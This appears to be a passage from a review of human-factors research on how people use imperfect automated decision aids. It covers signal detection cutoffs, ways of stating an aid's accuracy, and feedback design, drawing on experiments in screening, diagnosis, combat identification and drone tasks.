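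The meta-analysis did not clearly show that people react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. The slopes for unchecked acceptance of alarms and all-clears did not differ significantly, and the difference for checking was marginal (p = 0.08). But Schuler describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people seemed much more sensitive to misses. A fall in positive predictive value from 90% to 70% reduced unchecked acceptance of alarms by about a quarter, and a smaller fall in negative predictive value, from 98% to 93%, reduced unchecked acceptance of all-clears by about as much.

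Gérard and Manzey attribute this to a strong wish to avoid missing something. A simpler possibility is that people respond to how many times more often the aid fails, not to the change in percentage points. The share of wrong alarms tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong all-clears grew by a factor of 3.5, from 2% to 7%, so people may have treated both kinds of error much the same.

### When people have evidence of their own

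Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments, each with 36 to 40 participants, in which people could judge each case for themselves. Participants decided whether an image of blue and orange dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant color, so the images were hard to tell apart. The cover story was that the participants were geologists sorting two strains of a mineral.

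The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time. Its answer appeared before the image, and participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. After practicing with and without the aid, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with its help. The researchers treated "orange" as the signal.

| Experiment | What the aid provided | Hits and false alarms, alone | Hits and false alarms, with aid |
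|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer and strength of evidence | 0.82 and 0.14 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| 2 | Answer only | 0.83 and 0.13 | 0.89 and 0.08 |
| 3 | As in 1, with points for correct decisions | 0.82 and 0.14 | 0.90 and 0.10 |

The aid raised participants' accuracy from about 84% to about 90%, but they would have reached 93% by always following its answer.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven policies, using each participant's own sensitivity to predict the d′ each policy would give. The last column below pools the three experiments. A positive number means the policy would have done better than the participants.

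| Policy | How it works | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Add both pieces of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Add both pieces of evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Best contingent cutoffs | Shift one's own cutoff by the ideal amount after each answer | +0.69 |
| Either one is enough | Say "signal" if the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
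| Better one decides | Leave every decision to whichever is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Defer to the aid on a random 93% of cases | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Toss a coin whenever person and aid disagree | −0.27 |

Only the coin flip would clearly have done worse than the participants. Probability matching came closest to their sensitivity, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use it to roughly predict how well people will do with an aid.

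The participants weren't matching, because someone who defers on 93% of cases leans heavily towards the aid's answer, and they leaned towards it much less. They moved their cutoffs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Their average cutoff was −0.54 after "orange" and +0.60 after "blue", where the best values were −1.19 and +1.19. Researchers call such shifts sluggish, and people make similarly small adjustments when signals become rarer or the payoffs change.

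Someone with a d′ of 2 who used these average cutoffs would be correct about 92% of the time, compared with 90% for the participants. Some people probably moved their cutoffs much less than the average, which lowered the group's accuracy.

Another explanation fitted the data equally well. Participants might have followed the aid without further thought on some disagreements and trusted themselves on the rest, regardless of how clear the image was. The two explanations are hard to distinguish from counts of right and wrong answers. In the opening example, the user who accepts 60 of 80 right answers and 10 of 20 wrong ones could have a cutoff that shifts too little. But the same counts would come from a person who is right on two thirds of cases when working alone, follows the aid blindly on a random quarter, and ignores it on the others.

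Bartlett and McCarley favor sluggish cutoffs. The deference account fitted best when participants' rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always, and the two researchers doubt that people differ that much. They suggest testing directly whether people overrule the aid more often when their own evidence is strong, as people should if they use cutoffs.

Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, compared the two accounts at two levels of task difficulty. Participants judged whether numerical readings came from a signal or from noise. The best fit was a mixture, in which people shift their cutoff on some trials and defer to the aid on others. If this is right, persuading people to shift their cutoffs further would solve only part of the problem, because on some trials they aren't using their own evidence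 at all.

Neither the graded answers nor the points helped noticeably in the 2017 experiments. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 when its answers also gave the strength of its evidence and by 0.55 when they didn't. With points and a running total, the gain was 0.58. The experiments were too small to rule out benefits of up to about 0.27 from graded answers and 0.47 from points.

The participants may not have known how to use the graded answers. They saw messages such as "Orange 2.14" and knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but nobody told them how high the numbers usually went. Still, they had 50 practice trials with feedback on each, and a crude rule of following the aid when its number was high and their own judgment when it was low would have helped. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants ignored the numbers to save effort.

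### Better aids, larger losses

People depart further from the best policy as an aid becomes more accurate. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave participants aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved participants' decisions, but participants came close to the best policy with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the 96% aid.

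The doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) points out that ignoring a bad aid is nearly the right thing to do. A person with a d′ of 2 is right on 84.1% of cases alone. Making the best use of an aid would raise this to 84.6% if the aid is 60% reliable, and to nearly 97% if it is 96% reliable. Someone who ignores both aids loses half a percentage point with the poor one and more than 12 points with the good one, so their near-perfect score with the poor aid doesn't show good judgment.

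*Leaving money on the table* confirmed the pattern and extended it to task difficulty. Participants fell furthest below the best policy when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People should rely on the aid more in both situations, but participants didn't rely on it enough.

People can also rely too much on poor aids. Reviewing earlier work, Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even if they would do better without it. Reliance increases with an aid's reliability, but by too little, so people trust good aids too little and poor ones too much.

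People are also slow to adjust how much they use an aid. Schuler describes a 2023 maritime simulation by Hutchinson and colleagues, in which participants whose aid was 60% or 90% reliable used it too little at first and changed their behavior slowly. In an earlier study by the same group, a drop in reliability reduced people's use of the aid more than an equivalent rise increased it. A few bad experiences may therefore continue to affect how people use an aid after it improves.

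People may find it harder to allow for an aid's reliability when it changes from case to case. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sorted shapes into two categories with aids of different reliability. Reliability affected their performance less when the researchers mixed the aids at random than when each aid had its own block of trials.

### Realistic tasks and expert users

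The experiments in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) suggest that people do worse on a more familiar task than on the artificial one of sorting colored dots. Participants looked for a knife in colored X-ray images of bags, with an aid that was again 93% reliable. Their performance was closest to that of the coin-flip policy, the worst of the policies compared.

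People who settled every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin would have an accuracy halfway between their own and the aid's. Someone who is right on 84% of bags alone would be right on about 89%, four points less than the aid on its own. The experiments varied when the aid gave its answer, how certain the target was and how often it appeared, but performance was similar in all three.

Face matching gives the same result. A passport officer has to decide whether a traveler is the person in a photograph, and facial recognition software can help. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalyzed five face-matching experiments by Carragher and Hancock. People helped by the software consistently did worse than the software alone.

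Experts know the task better than most participants in these experiments, and may know more about their own strengths. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested professional radiologists, varying whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they had contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't uniformly improve them, and the radiologists failed to capture all of the potential gain.

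The contrast suggests that the radiologists' difficulty was not with new evidence in general. Contextual information adds to what a radiologist already knows about the patient, but a prediction may conflict with the radiologist's own reading of the same image, and the radiologist then has to decide which to believe.

Other professionals have had mixed results. The certified baggage screeners mentioned earlier gained no significant benefit from their aid. The security inspectors were good at overruling the model's alarms but usually wrong to overrule its all-clears.

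In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, specialists did slightly better than they would have by always agreeing with the AI. When they saw its diagnosis without any marking of the image, they gave 224 correct responses out of 300, while always agreeing would have given 210. They were correct in 199 of the 210 responses where the AI was right and in 25 of the 90 where it was wrong.

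An aid that is right 70% of the time leaves specialists more errors to catch than one that is right 93% of the time. If the optometrists were about as accurate as the AI on their own, this was also the situation where, by Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, combining a person's judgment with an aid's helps most. Even so, the optometrists were wrong on nearly three quarters of the cases that the AI got wrong. Some of those cases may have been so difficult that the optometrists would have got them wrong without the AI.

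### Three faults behind poor agreement

The user in the opening example accepted 75% of the aid's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Given how well this user can tell right answers from wrong ones, that would be the best policy if the aid were right 56% of the time, but it is right 80% of the time.

The user may underestimate the aid's accuracy, believing that it is right little more than half the time. They may also overestimate their own accuracy, which has much the same effect. Researchers call these misjudgments appraisal errors. Someone who makes one needs better information about how often they and the aid are right.

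The user may instead know that the aid is right 80% of the time but follow a poor rule, such as matching or shifting the cutoff too little. This is close to what researchers call an intent error, in which a person knows that the aid would do better and still doesn't use it. A wrong estimate of the aid's accuracy would produce the same acceptance rates, so a researcher has to ask the user how accurate they think the aid is.

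Bartlett and McCarley's participants probably had a poor rule for deciding when to agree with the aid. They knew from the instructions that it was right 93% of the time, and feedback after every trial gave them a chance to learn how they compared with it. Swanson cites an experiment by Wiegmann and Cristina in which people began to ignore an aid even though they knew they did better with it. Telling such people again how accurate the aid is probably wouldn't change much.

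A user can also fail to tell good advice from bad in individual cases. Even with a correct estimate and the best rule, the user in the example would get only about 80 of 100 cases right, because they can hardly tell which answers to reject. If their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) rose from 0.67 to 1.52, they could get 85 right.

Difficulty telling right advice from wrong is often the hardest fault to correct. After an alarm, deciding whether the aid is right is the same task as deciding whether there is a signal. If a person's errors are unrelated to the aid's, their d′ for advice therefore equals their d′ on the task. To improve it, they have to get better at the task or learn something about when the aid fails, such as how strong its evidence is or which objects it tends to get wrong.

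## Telling users how accurate the aid is

The simplest way to correct a user's estimate of an aid's accuracy is to tell them how often it is right. Otherwise, users have to guess from the aid's reputation and the errors they happen to notice. Users who are given an accuracy figure still have to work out a rule for when to agree.

Users who have only the aid's answer can maximise their accuracy if they know how often the aid is right. For users who also have evidence of their own, the best cutoff in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* also depends on their sensitivity (d′). Suppose two screeners are correctly told that 80% of alarms are right. A screener with a d′ of 2 should overrule about 62% of the false alarms, while one with a d′ of 1 should overrule only about 19%. Both need to know how good they are at the task to use the 80% figure properly.

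### Which figure to state

Designers can choose among several accuracy figures, but most of them don't give the chance that the answer on the screen is right. The table uses the less reliable of two simulated threat detectors from the experiment in *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019). In 50 trials, 15 of them with a threat, the detector gave 13 correct alarms, 11 false alarms, 2 misses and 24 correct all-clears. The last column shows the figures for the same detector when only 1 case in 100 contains a threat.

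| Figure | What it measures | Threats in 30% of cases | Threats in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | Share of all answers that are right | 74% | 69% |
| Hit rate | Share of threats that set off an alarm | 87% | 87% |
| Correct rejection rate | Share of harmless cases that get an all-clear | 69% | 69% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are right | 54% | 3% |
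| Negative predictive value | Share of all-clears that are right | 92% | 99.8% |

This detector's all-clears are right 92% of the time and its alarms 54% of the time. A user who mistook its hit rate (87%) and correct rejection rate (69%) for these predictive values would trust the alarms more than the all-clears. Overall reliability is less misleading in the experiment, but it barely changes when threats become rare, even though the alarms go from right about half the time to nearly always wrong.

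Users can work out predictive values from the hit and correct rejection rates if they also know how common threats are. According to Du and colleagues, users may have trouble with this because they may not know how common threats are, may ignore that information, or may confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm.

The experiment compared the three kinds of statement directly. Sixty university students used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones on course while looking for people in the drones' photographs. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second. The detector announced "Danger" or stayed silent, and participants could accept its answer or switch to the photographs to check. In each 10-second trial, they could earn up to 10 points for steering and 5 for detection.

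The researchers told one group the detector's overall reliability, another its two predictive values, and the third its hit and correct rejection rates. They explained each group's statistics, had each participant calculate them for an example, and kept the figures on the screen throughout. Every participant did 50 trials with each of two detectors and saw their results after each trial.

| Detector | Figures on the screen | Alarms accepted unchecked | All-clears accepted unchecked | Points per trial (of 15) |
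|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable | Overall: 74% | 32% | 47% | 10.58 |
| Less reliable | Predictive values: 54% and 92% | 18% | 84% | 10.97 |
| Less reliable | Hit and correct rejection rates: 87% and 69% | 33% | 38% | 9.93 |
| More reliable | Overall: 90% | 58% | 80% | 12.15 |
| More reliable | Predictive values: 78% and 97% | 48% | 91% | 12.22 |
| More reliable | Hit and correct rejection rates: 93% and 89% | 55% | 60% | 11.38 |

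Participants who saw hit and correct rejection rates earned significantly fewer points than either of the other groups. They checked all-clears far more often than participants who saw predictive values, and this checking took them away from steering. The three groups detected threats and trusted the detector about equally, and they did not differ significantly in how they treated alarms.

Participants seem to have responded to the number itself, regardless of what it measured. The figures about all-clears were 69%, 74%, 89%, 90%, 92% and 97%, and the share of all-clears that participants accepted unchecked rose with each increase, from 38% to 91%. Part of that rise reflects the better detector, but the share also rose with the figure within each detector, where only the statement differed. Participants who saw a correct rejection rate of 69% behaved roughly as if 69% of all-clears were right,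 even though they had just learned the definition and practiced the calculation.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the hit and correct rejection rates, because the researchers didn't tell participants how common threats were, so participants had to estimate that from their results before they could use Bayes' theorem. Someone who knew that 30% of cases contained a threat might do better, though they would still have to do the arithmetic while steering.

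Du and colleagues also make the doubtful assumption that the ideal rate of acceptance equals the predictive value, so that a user should check 8 of every 100 all-clears if 92 are right. This amounts to probability matching. If each check lost participants as many points as Schuler later estimated for the same simulation, they should have accepted every answer from both detectors. In that case, predictive values brought people closer to the best policy for all-clears, but may have moved them further from it for the less reliable detector's alarms, since a stated 54% sounds like a reason to check.

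### Comparisons with no statement

Du and colleagues gave every group some information, so their experiment can't show that any of the statements was better than no statement. Research on combat identification does make this comparison. The aid in these experiments imitates a device that soldiers mount on a rifle. The device sends a laser signal to the person in the sights, and a transponder on an ally's helmet replies. A reply identifies the person as friendly. If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown", because the person may be an enemy, a civilian, or an ally whose transponder doesn't work.

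Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, told half of their participants how often the aid's answer "unknown" meant an enemy. "Friendly" was always correct, so participants only had to judge the reliability of "unknown". Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a project report for Defence R&D Canada, explains that the researchers measured reliance by comparing the cutoff for shooting implied by each participant's hits and false alarms with the best cutoff, which they calculated from the share of enemies and the payoffs. Being too ready to shoot after "unknown" counted as relying on the aid too much, and being too reluctant counted as relying on it too little.

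Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, and those who learned the true figure relied on the aid more appropriately. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it. But belief and reliance were not highly correlated, which is harder to explain if people simply learn the figure and adjust their rule for when to agree with the aid. Bryant takes these correlations as a sign that belief affects reliance through trust. If so, a stated figure has to change how much people trust the aid before it changes how much they rely on it.

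How an interface presents the figure also matters. In a 2011 follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared a pie chart with a random mesh, a patch of graphics that dims and breaks up as reliability falls. Each display was either part of the aid's answer or separate from it. According to Bryant, the mesh improved participants' ability to tell friend from enemy, and the integrated displays led to more appropriate reliance. With an integrated display, users see how reliable the aid is whenever they read its answer, which probably matters when they have only seconds to decide whether to shoot.

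Later Canadian work used an automatic target-detection aid that was between 50% and 100% reliable. The researchers told participants how reliable it was and how likely it was to detect a soldier as opposed to a civilian. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, the researcher Justin Hollands reports that participants who knew the aid's bias identified targets more in line with that bias. The information influenced them, but following an aid's bias isn't necessarily an improvement, because if an aid too readily marks civilians as soldiers, its user should lean the other way.

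In a 2004 study by Bagheri and Jamieson, participants who were told how reliable an automated system was showed no clear gain in trust or performance over participants in an earlier study who had not been told. They steered, managed fuel and monitored the system, which reset gauges that showed abnormal readings. The system sometimes missed an abnormal reading, and the participant then had to step in. The researchers described the system as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" reliable, depending on the context.

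Du and colleagues point out that these figures were in effect hit rates, which would explain why they didn't help. Participants needed to know how often a gauge the automation had left alone was abnormal. If 2 readings in 100 are abnormal and the automation catches one of them, only about 1 in 100 of the readings it leaves alone needs attention. A participant told "slightly above 50%" could take the number to be much higher. The wording was also vague. In addition, the comparison was with an earlier study, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between groups in the same experiment.

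### Final behavior or speed of adjustment

A statement of the aid's accuracy might change what users eventually do, or it might only help them learn sooner what they would have learned anyway. Schuler examined this in two studies. The first reanalyzed data from Du and colleagues, comparing the first 25 trials with each detector to the last 25.

The differences in how often participants accepted all-clears appeared early and lasted. In the second half of the trials with the less reliable detector, 14 of the 20 participants who saw predictive values consistently accepted its all-clears without checking, compared with 2 of 20 who saw overall reliability and 5 of 20 who saw hit and correct rejection rates. Among those who saw hit and correct rejection rates, the number who consistently checked all-clears rose from 6 to 11. Seeing results after every trial did not teach them that checking mostly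 wasted points.

Participants who saw predictive values accepted fewer alarms unchecked at first. With the more reliable detector, whose alarms were right 78% of the time, they accepted 36% of alarms unchecked in the first half and 59% in the second. The other two groups started at 57% and 59%, and their rates fell slightly. So a correct and relevant figure wasn't enough by itself for participants to settle on a policy. They apparently needed experience before they acted on it.

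Because fifty trials may be too few for behavior to settle, Schuler ran a second experiment with 100 trials and a single aid. The aid's alarms were right 67% of the time and its all-clears 75%. One group of 26 participants saw these predictive values as percentages, another saw them as frequencies, and a third received no information in advance. All participants learned their results after each trial.

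| | No information | Percentages | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms accepted unchecked, first quarter | 33% | 30% | 27% |
| Alarms accepted unchecked, last quarter | 55% | 57% | 55% |
| All-clears accepted unchecked, first quarter | 28% | 29% | 48% |
| All-clears accepted unchecked, last quarter | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Points per 25 trials, last quarter | 276 | 280 | 284 |

Telling participants how accurate the aid was did not significantly affect how often they accepted alarms or all-clears, or their total scores. By the last quarter, all three groups accepted alarms at nearly the same rate. Schuler concludes that informed participants adjusted slightly faster. Their behavior had mostly levelled off by the third quarter, while the uninformed participants' behavior was still changing in the fourth.

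Even the evidence for faster adjustment is weak. Schuler reports no statistical test of the difference in speed, and the uninformed group came from an earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If the third group was still changing at the end, the experiment doesn't show where it would have settled.

One result did seem to favor frequencies, as more participants in that group consistently accepted all-clears without checking them. Schuler reports the difference as highly significant, but the test counts each participant four times, once per quarter, as if they were four people. In the last quarter alone, 10 of 26 participants given frequencies consistently accepted all-clears unchecked, compared with 5 given percentages and 4 given no information. That difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

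The experiment was also a weak test of frequencies, because their main advantage is making Bayes' theorem easier to apply. A designer could describe the less reliable detector in the first table like this: of 50 cases, 15 contain a threat, and the aid gives an alarm on 13 of these and on 11 of the other 35. The user can then see that 13 of 24 alarms are right. Someone who already has the predictive value doesn't need to do this calculation, and "67 of 100 alarms are right" contains the same information as "67%". Frequencies might help much more with the hit and correct rejection rates that participants in the earlier experiment used badly.

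The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Participants who get their results after every trial can learn an aid's accuracy from experience, so a correct statement of it helps them only at first. But a figure that is easy to misread can hinder them for at least 50 trials. Outside the laboratory, where users may never find out which all-clears were wrong, a statement could help more than it helped Schuler's participants.

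### Wrong and outdated figures

The accuracy figure users receive may also be wrong. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) told each participant that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was actually right 75% of the time. Participants' expectations at first matched the figure they were given. Those told 90% corrected their estimate after the first day, but those told 60% kept underestimating the aid throughout both experiments, which lasted two and four days. The groups hardly differed in how they used the aid.

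A designer who understates an aid's accuracy as a precaution may therefore give users a lasting misconception. The same could happen if an aid improves but its description isn't updated. The groups used the aid very similarly, which is reassuring when a stated figure is wrong, but also suggests that correct figures have little influence on use.

The model of contingent cutoffs gives an estimate of how much a wrong accuracy figure would harm someone who did act on it. Suppose again that half of all cases contain a signal and that the person is right on 84.1% of cases alone. If they believe the aid is right 75% of the time when it is really right 93.3% of the time, and set their cutoffs to match, they make 92.2% of decisions correctly instead of 94.9%. If they believe it is right 93.3% of the time when it is really right 75% of the time, they get 83.6% instead of 87.3%, and would do slightly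 better without the aid.

An accuracy figure that was correct in testing can be wrong for the user's own cases. Hit and correct rejection rates usually carry over to a new site if the cases are of the same kind. Predictive values are the easiest figures for users to apply, but they are the least safe to print in a manual because they depend on how common signals are at each site.

A site can calculate predictive values from its own records, although small samples give rough estimates. If 13 of the first 24 alarms are correct, the true share could plausibly be from about 35% to 72%. The accuracy of all-clears is harder to measure, because a missed signal usually goes unnoticed. Somebody has to check a sample of all-clears to estimate how many are wrong, and the sample has to be large when misses are rare.

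An average accuracy figure can also mislead users about the cases where they most want help. Suppose an aid is right on 70% of cluttered bags, which make up a fifth of the total, and on almost 99% of the others, for an average of 93%. A screener who relies on the 93% figure but consults the aid mainly about cluttered bags would trust it far too much. Separate figures for cluttered and uncluttered bags would help, provided the screener can tell which kind they are looking at.

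### Why a correct figure can leave the rule unchanged

Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew that their aid was right 93% of the time, but on average they moved their cutoffs only about half as far as they should have. If shifting a cutoff was really their strategy, they acted as though the aid were right about 78% of the time.

Overconfidence alone is unlikely to explain this. The best shift is smaller for people with higher sensitivity, so people who overestimate their own sensitivity will move the cutoff too little even if they accept the aid's stated accuracy. But to justify a shift half as large as the best one, participants would have had to believe their sensitivity was twice what it was. They would have had to think they were right on about 98% of cases without the aid, when they were right on about 84% and saw their result after every trial.

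They may instead have doubted the figure, or believed it but not known how to use it. In Wang, Jamieson and Hollands's experiment, too, people's beliefs about the aid were only loosely related to how they used it. A more recent experiment, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), gave people feedback intended to bring their trust into line with the automation's abilities, but it did not improve how accurately they used the automation. Feedback differs from a stated accuracy, but the result fits the older pattern that a better idea of what an aid can do doesn't reliably lead to better decisions about when to follow it.

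Users can also respond to a stated accuracy in several ways. Someone told that the aid is 93% accurate could agree every time, agree on a random 93% of cases, or agree unless they have strong evidence against its answer. The second approach, called probability matching, follows the figure most literally but does worse than the aid alone.

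## Giving feedback on the user's and the aid's results

Users who know how accurate an aid is still have to find out how accurate they are themselves. They can learn both from outcome feedback, which shows them the correct answer after they decide. With enough feedback, they can also learn whether they or the aid is more accurate, and on which kinds of cases.

How much users learn from feedback depends on its form. If a user is right on 80% of cases alone, an aid is right on 85%, and their errors are unrelated, then in 100 cases both will be right on 68 and both wrong on 3. Only the aid will be right on another 17, and only the user on 12. Feedback after each case shows the user all of these results, but they have to keep count in their head. A running score usually counts only final answers, so a user with a score of 83 can't tell that always agreeing with the aid would have given them 85.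 A summary that puts the two error counts side by side, 20 for the user alone and 15 for the aid, shows this.

Such a summary needs a count of the user's unaided errors, so the user must answer some cases without seeing the aid's answer. It also suggests always agreeing with the aid, but this user would do better with the best contingent cutoffs, getting about 89% right by overruling the aid when their own evidence is strong. The two error totals don't show the user which cases those are.

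### Seeing the score and ignoring it

In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs and learned how many errors they and an automated aid had made. Most students chose to rely on their own answers even when the aid had made about half as many errors as they had. The researchers suggested that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its errors stand out. If so, an aid's error count can disappoint users even when it is lower than their own.

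Feedback can lead people away from a good rule. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which participants judged from three grades whether a student had earned honours. Participants had a simple rule that was right 70% of the time: answer "honours" if the student has two or more A's. The researchers warned some of them that people who tried to beat the rule did a lot worse. Most participants still departed from the rule and scored lower than it would have, and they did so more when they got feedback. Feedback on every case shows people that the rule fails three times in ten, and they may take each failure as a sign that a cleverer rule exists.

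### An algorithm that is better only on hard cases

In those two studies, people would have done better by deferring every time. Liang and colleagues designed a task in which people had to be selective about when to defer. Half the images were easy for people and half were hard, but the algorithm was right on 70% of both, and participants knew this. The table uses the typical participant's unaided accuracy, which was about 95% on the easy images and 52% on the hard ones.

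| Policy | Easier images | Harder images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decide alone | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
| Always follow the algorithm | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follow it only on harder images | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

A participant who compared only the overall figures, 73.5% and 70%, would ignore the algorithm in every case and lose nine percentage points. Feedback therefore has to show separate results for the kinds of case on which the user and the aid differ.

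In the first experiment, 55 students sorted mammograms into cancerous and normal, and 32 others judged whether a field of moving dots was drifting left or right. They practiced on easier images with feedback, then took a test without feedback. On some test trials, an algorithm's recommendation appeared automatically. It improved accuracy on easier images by only 2 or 3 percentage points, since participants were already right about nine times in ten and could overrule its mistakes. On harder images, it raised accuracy by 13 points for mammograms and 4 for dots. Even with the recommendation, participants got only about 60% of the harder images right, ten points below the algorithm's accuracy. They used it selectively before receiving any feedback on harder images, presumably because they could tell when they were guessing.

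The second experiment used only the dots, and its 162 students had to ask for the recommendation and wait a second for it. Half of them practiced on harder images as well as easier ones. Half also saw a summary after each block of 80 trials, with their own accuracy on each kind of image and the number of times they had asked for help.

Practice on harder images led participants to request the recommendation more often on harder test images (40% of them, compared with 30% for those who had practiced only on easier images). Both groups requested it on about 8% of easier images. The summaries had no overall effect, but among participants who had practiced only on easier images, those who saw summaries made fewer requests (on 15% of all trials, compared with 24%). Liang and colleagues suggest that these participants used the summaries to follow their own improvement. The summaries did not include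 the algorithm's results, so they may have encouraged people to try to beat their own last score.

In the third experiment, the summaries showed the algorithm's accuracy next to the participant's. All 65 students practiced on both kinds of image and could earn a bonus for scoring above 65% on harder images in at least two of six blocks. Half of them also got a hint that they could reach 70% on harder images by using the algorithm for those images. After each block, the researchers told this half how much better or worse they would have done if they had followed the hint.

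Participants with the hint asked for help on 56% of harder images and got 65% of them right, compared with 47% and 63% for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The hint group passed the 65% mark in more blocks (an average of 4.2, compared with 3.3), but this comparison seems to leave out the 15 participants who never earned the bonus.

These experiments are weak evidence for side-by-side feedback, despite the paper's claim that accuracy comparisons promote the use of an aid. Everyone in the third experiment saw the comparison, so there was no group without it to measure its effect against. Participants asked for help on harder images more often than in the second experiment, but the bonus scheme had changed too.

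The experiments show that people can know what would improve their score and still not do it. Some participants said they wanted to compete against the algorithm. Others may have wanted to get better at the task, or disliked the one-second wait. More feedback on accuracy wouldn't remove any of these reasons.

The selective strategy was also unusually easy to find, because participants could see which images were hard and the algorithm did equally well on hard and easy ones. Difficulty is a much poorer guide to when the user should agree if the aid does badly on the same cases as the user.

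### Learning from the result of every trial

Schuler gave 125 students no advance information about the aid, so they had to learn about it from their accuracy and score, which they saw after each of 100 trials. The task was the drone simulation described earlier, in which checking an answer took too much attention from steering to be worthwhile. Each group of 25 had an aid with a different positive predictive value. The table compares the first 25 trials with the last 25.

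| Alarms that were right | Best policy for alarms | Accepted unchecked | Rejected unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Reject all | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
| 33% | Reject all | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 46% | Reject all | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
| 57% | Accept all | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 67% | Accept all | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

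Four of the groups moved towards the best policy but were still far from it after 100 trials. The group whose alarms were right 46% of the time accepted more of them, although rejecting them was slightly better. Its participants heard 52 alarms, 24 right and 28 wrong, so they could hardly have noticed that more were wrong, and accepting them made little difference to their detection scores.

Responses to all-clears also improved slowly. Participants in every group should have accepted all of them without checking, since between 75% and 96% were right. The groups accepted between 17% and 47% without checking at first, and between 33% and 66% by the last quarter.

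Every group got feedback, so some of this change may have come from practice or from participants getting tired of checking. But fatigue doesn't explain why they accepted more alarms from the better aids and rejected more from the worse ones, so they must have learned something from the feedback. Participants also rated their trust after every trial, and their average ratings did not change significantly over the same period. Either behavior can change without much change in trust, or some participants' trust rose while others' fell.

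The averages also hide large differences between people. In the group whose alarms were right 67% of the time, 7 of 25 participants accepted at least 90% of alarms by the last quarter, up from 2 in the first. Another 7 were still checking at least 90% of them.

Progress may have been slow partly because the score was a poor guide to how much checking hurt steering. In every group, participants earned 40 to 50 more points in the last quarter than in the first, mostly because they steered better. In the 67% group, the average steering score rose from 144 to 188 while the detection score fell from 91 to 87. Someone who checked every alarm would also have seen their score rise as they got used to the joystick, and could easily have concluded that checking worked. To find out how much a check hurt their steering, they would have had to compare trials with and without one. A designer could show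 users their average steering score for each kind of trial.

*Adapting to Imperfect Automation* (Schuler and Yang, 2023) found similar changes among 41 students using an aid whose alarms were right 70% of the time and whose all-clears were right 84% of the time. Between the first and last quarters, the share of alarms that students accepted without checking rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of all-clears rose from 44% to 65%. Few individuals were drifting towards probability matching, although the group as a whole seemed to be. In the last quarter, 16 students accepted more than 90% of alarms unchecked, and 15 accepted fewer than 10%.

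The paper describes both patterns as extreme strategies and calls the second one disuse. But its definition of disuse includes people who checked every alarm and then agreed with the correct ones. They were using the aid, though in a way that lost them points on the other task.

### When the aid's reliability changes

Feedback also has to show when an aid gets better or worse. Hutchinson, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, had participants classify ships using automation whose reliability changed without warning. After each ship, participants saw the correct classification along with their own and the automation's, and estimated how reliable the automation was. A period of low reliability lowered their estimates even after reliability was high again. It also weakened the link between those estimates and how often participants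 accepted the automation's advice.

In a related experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues, the automation was either 90% or 60% reliable at first, then 75% reliable for everyone. Participants initially underestimated its reliability. After the change, both groups' estimates moved towards 75% without reaching it, and estimates were lower immediately after a mistake. Participants accepted more advice when they rated the automation as more reliable than themselves, so they were making the comparison that feedback is supposed to support, but with inaccurate estimates of the automation's reliability.

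A simple model of learning shows how much one mistake by the aid can harm a user's judgement of it. Suppose the user moves their estimate of the aid's accuracy a tenth of the way towards each new result, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. If the estimate is 85%, one mistake lowers it to 76.5%. A user who is right 80% of the time will then think they are more accurate than the aid until it has given two more right answers.

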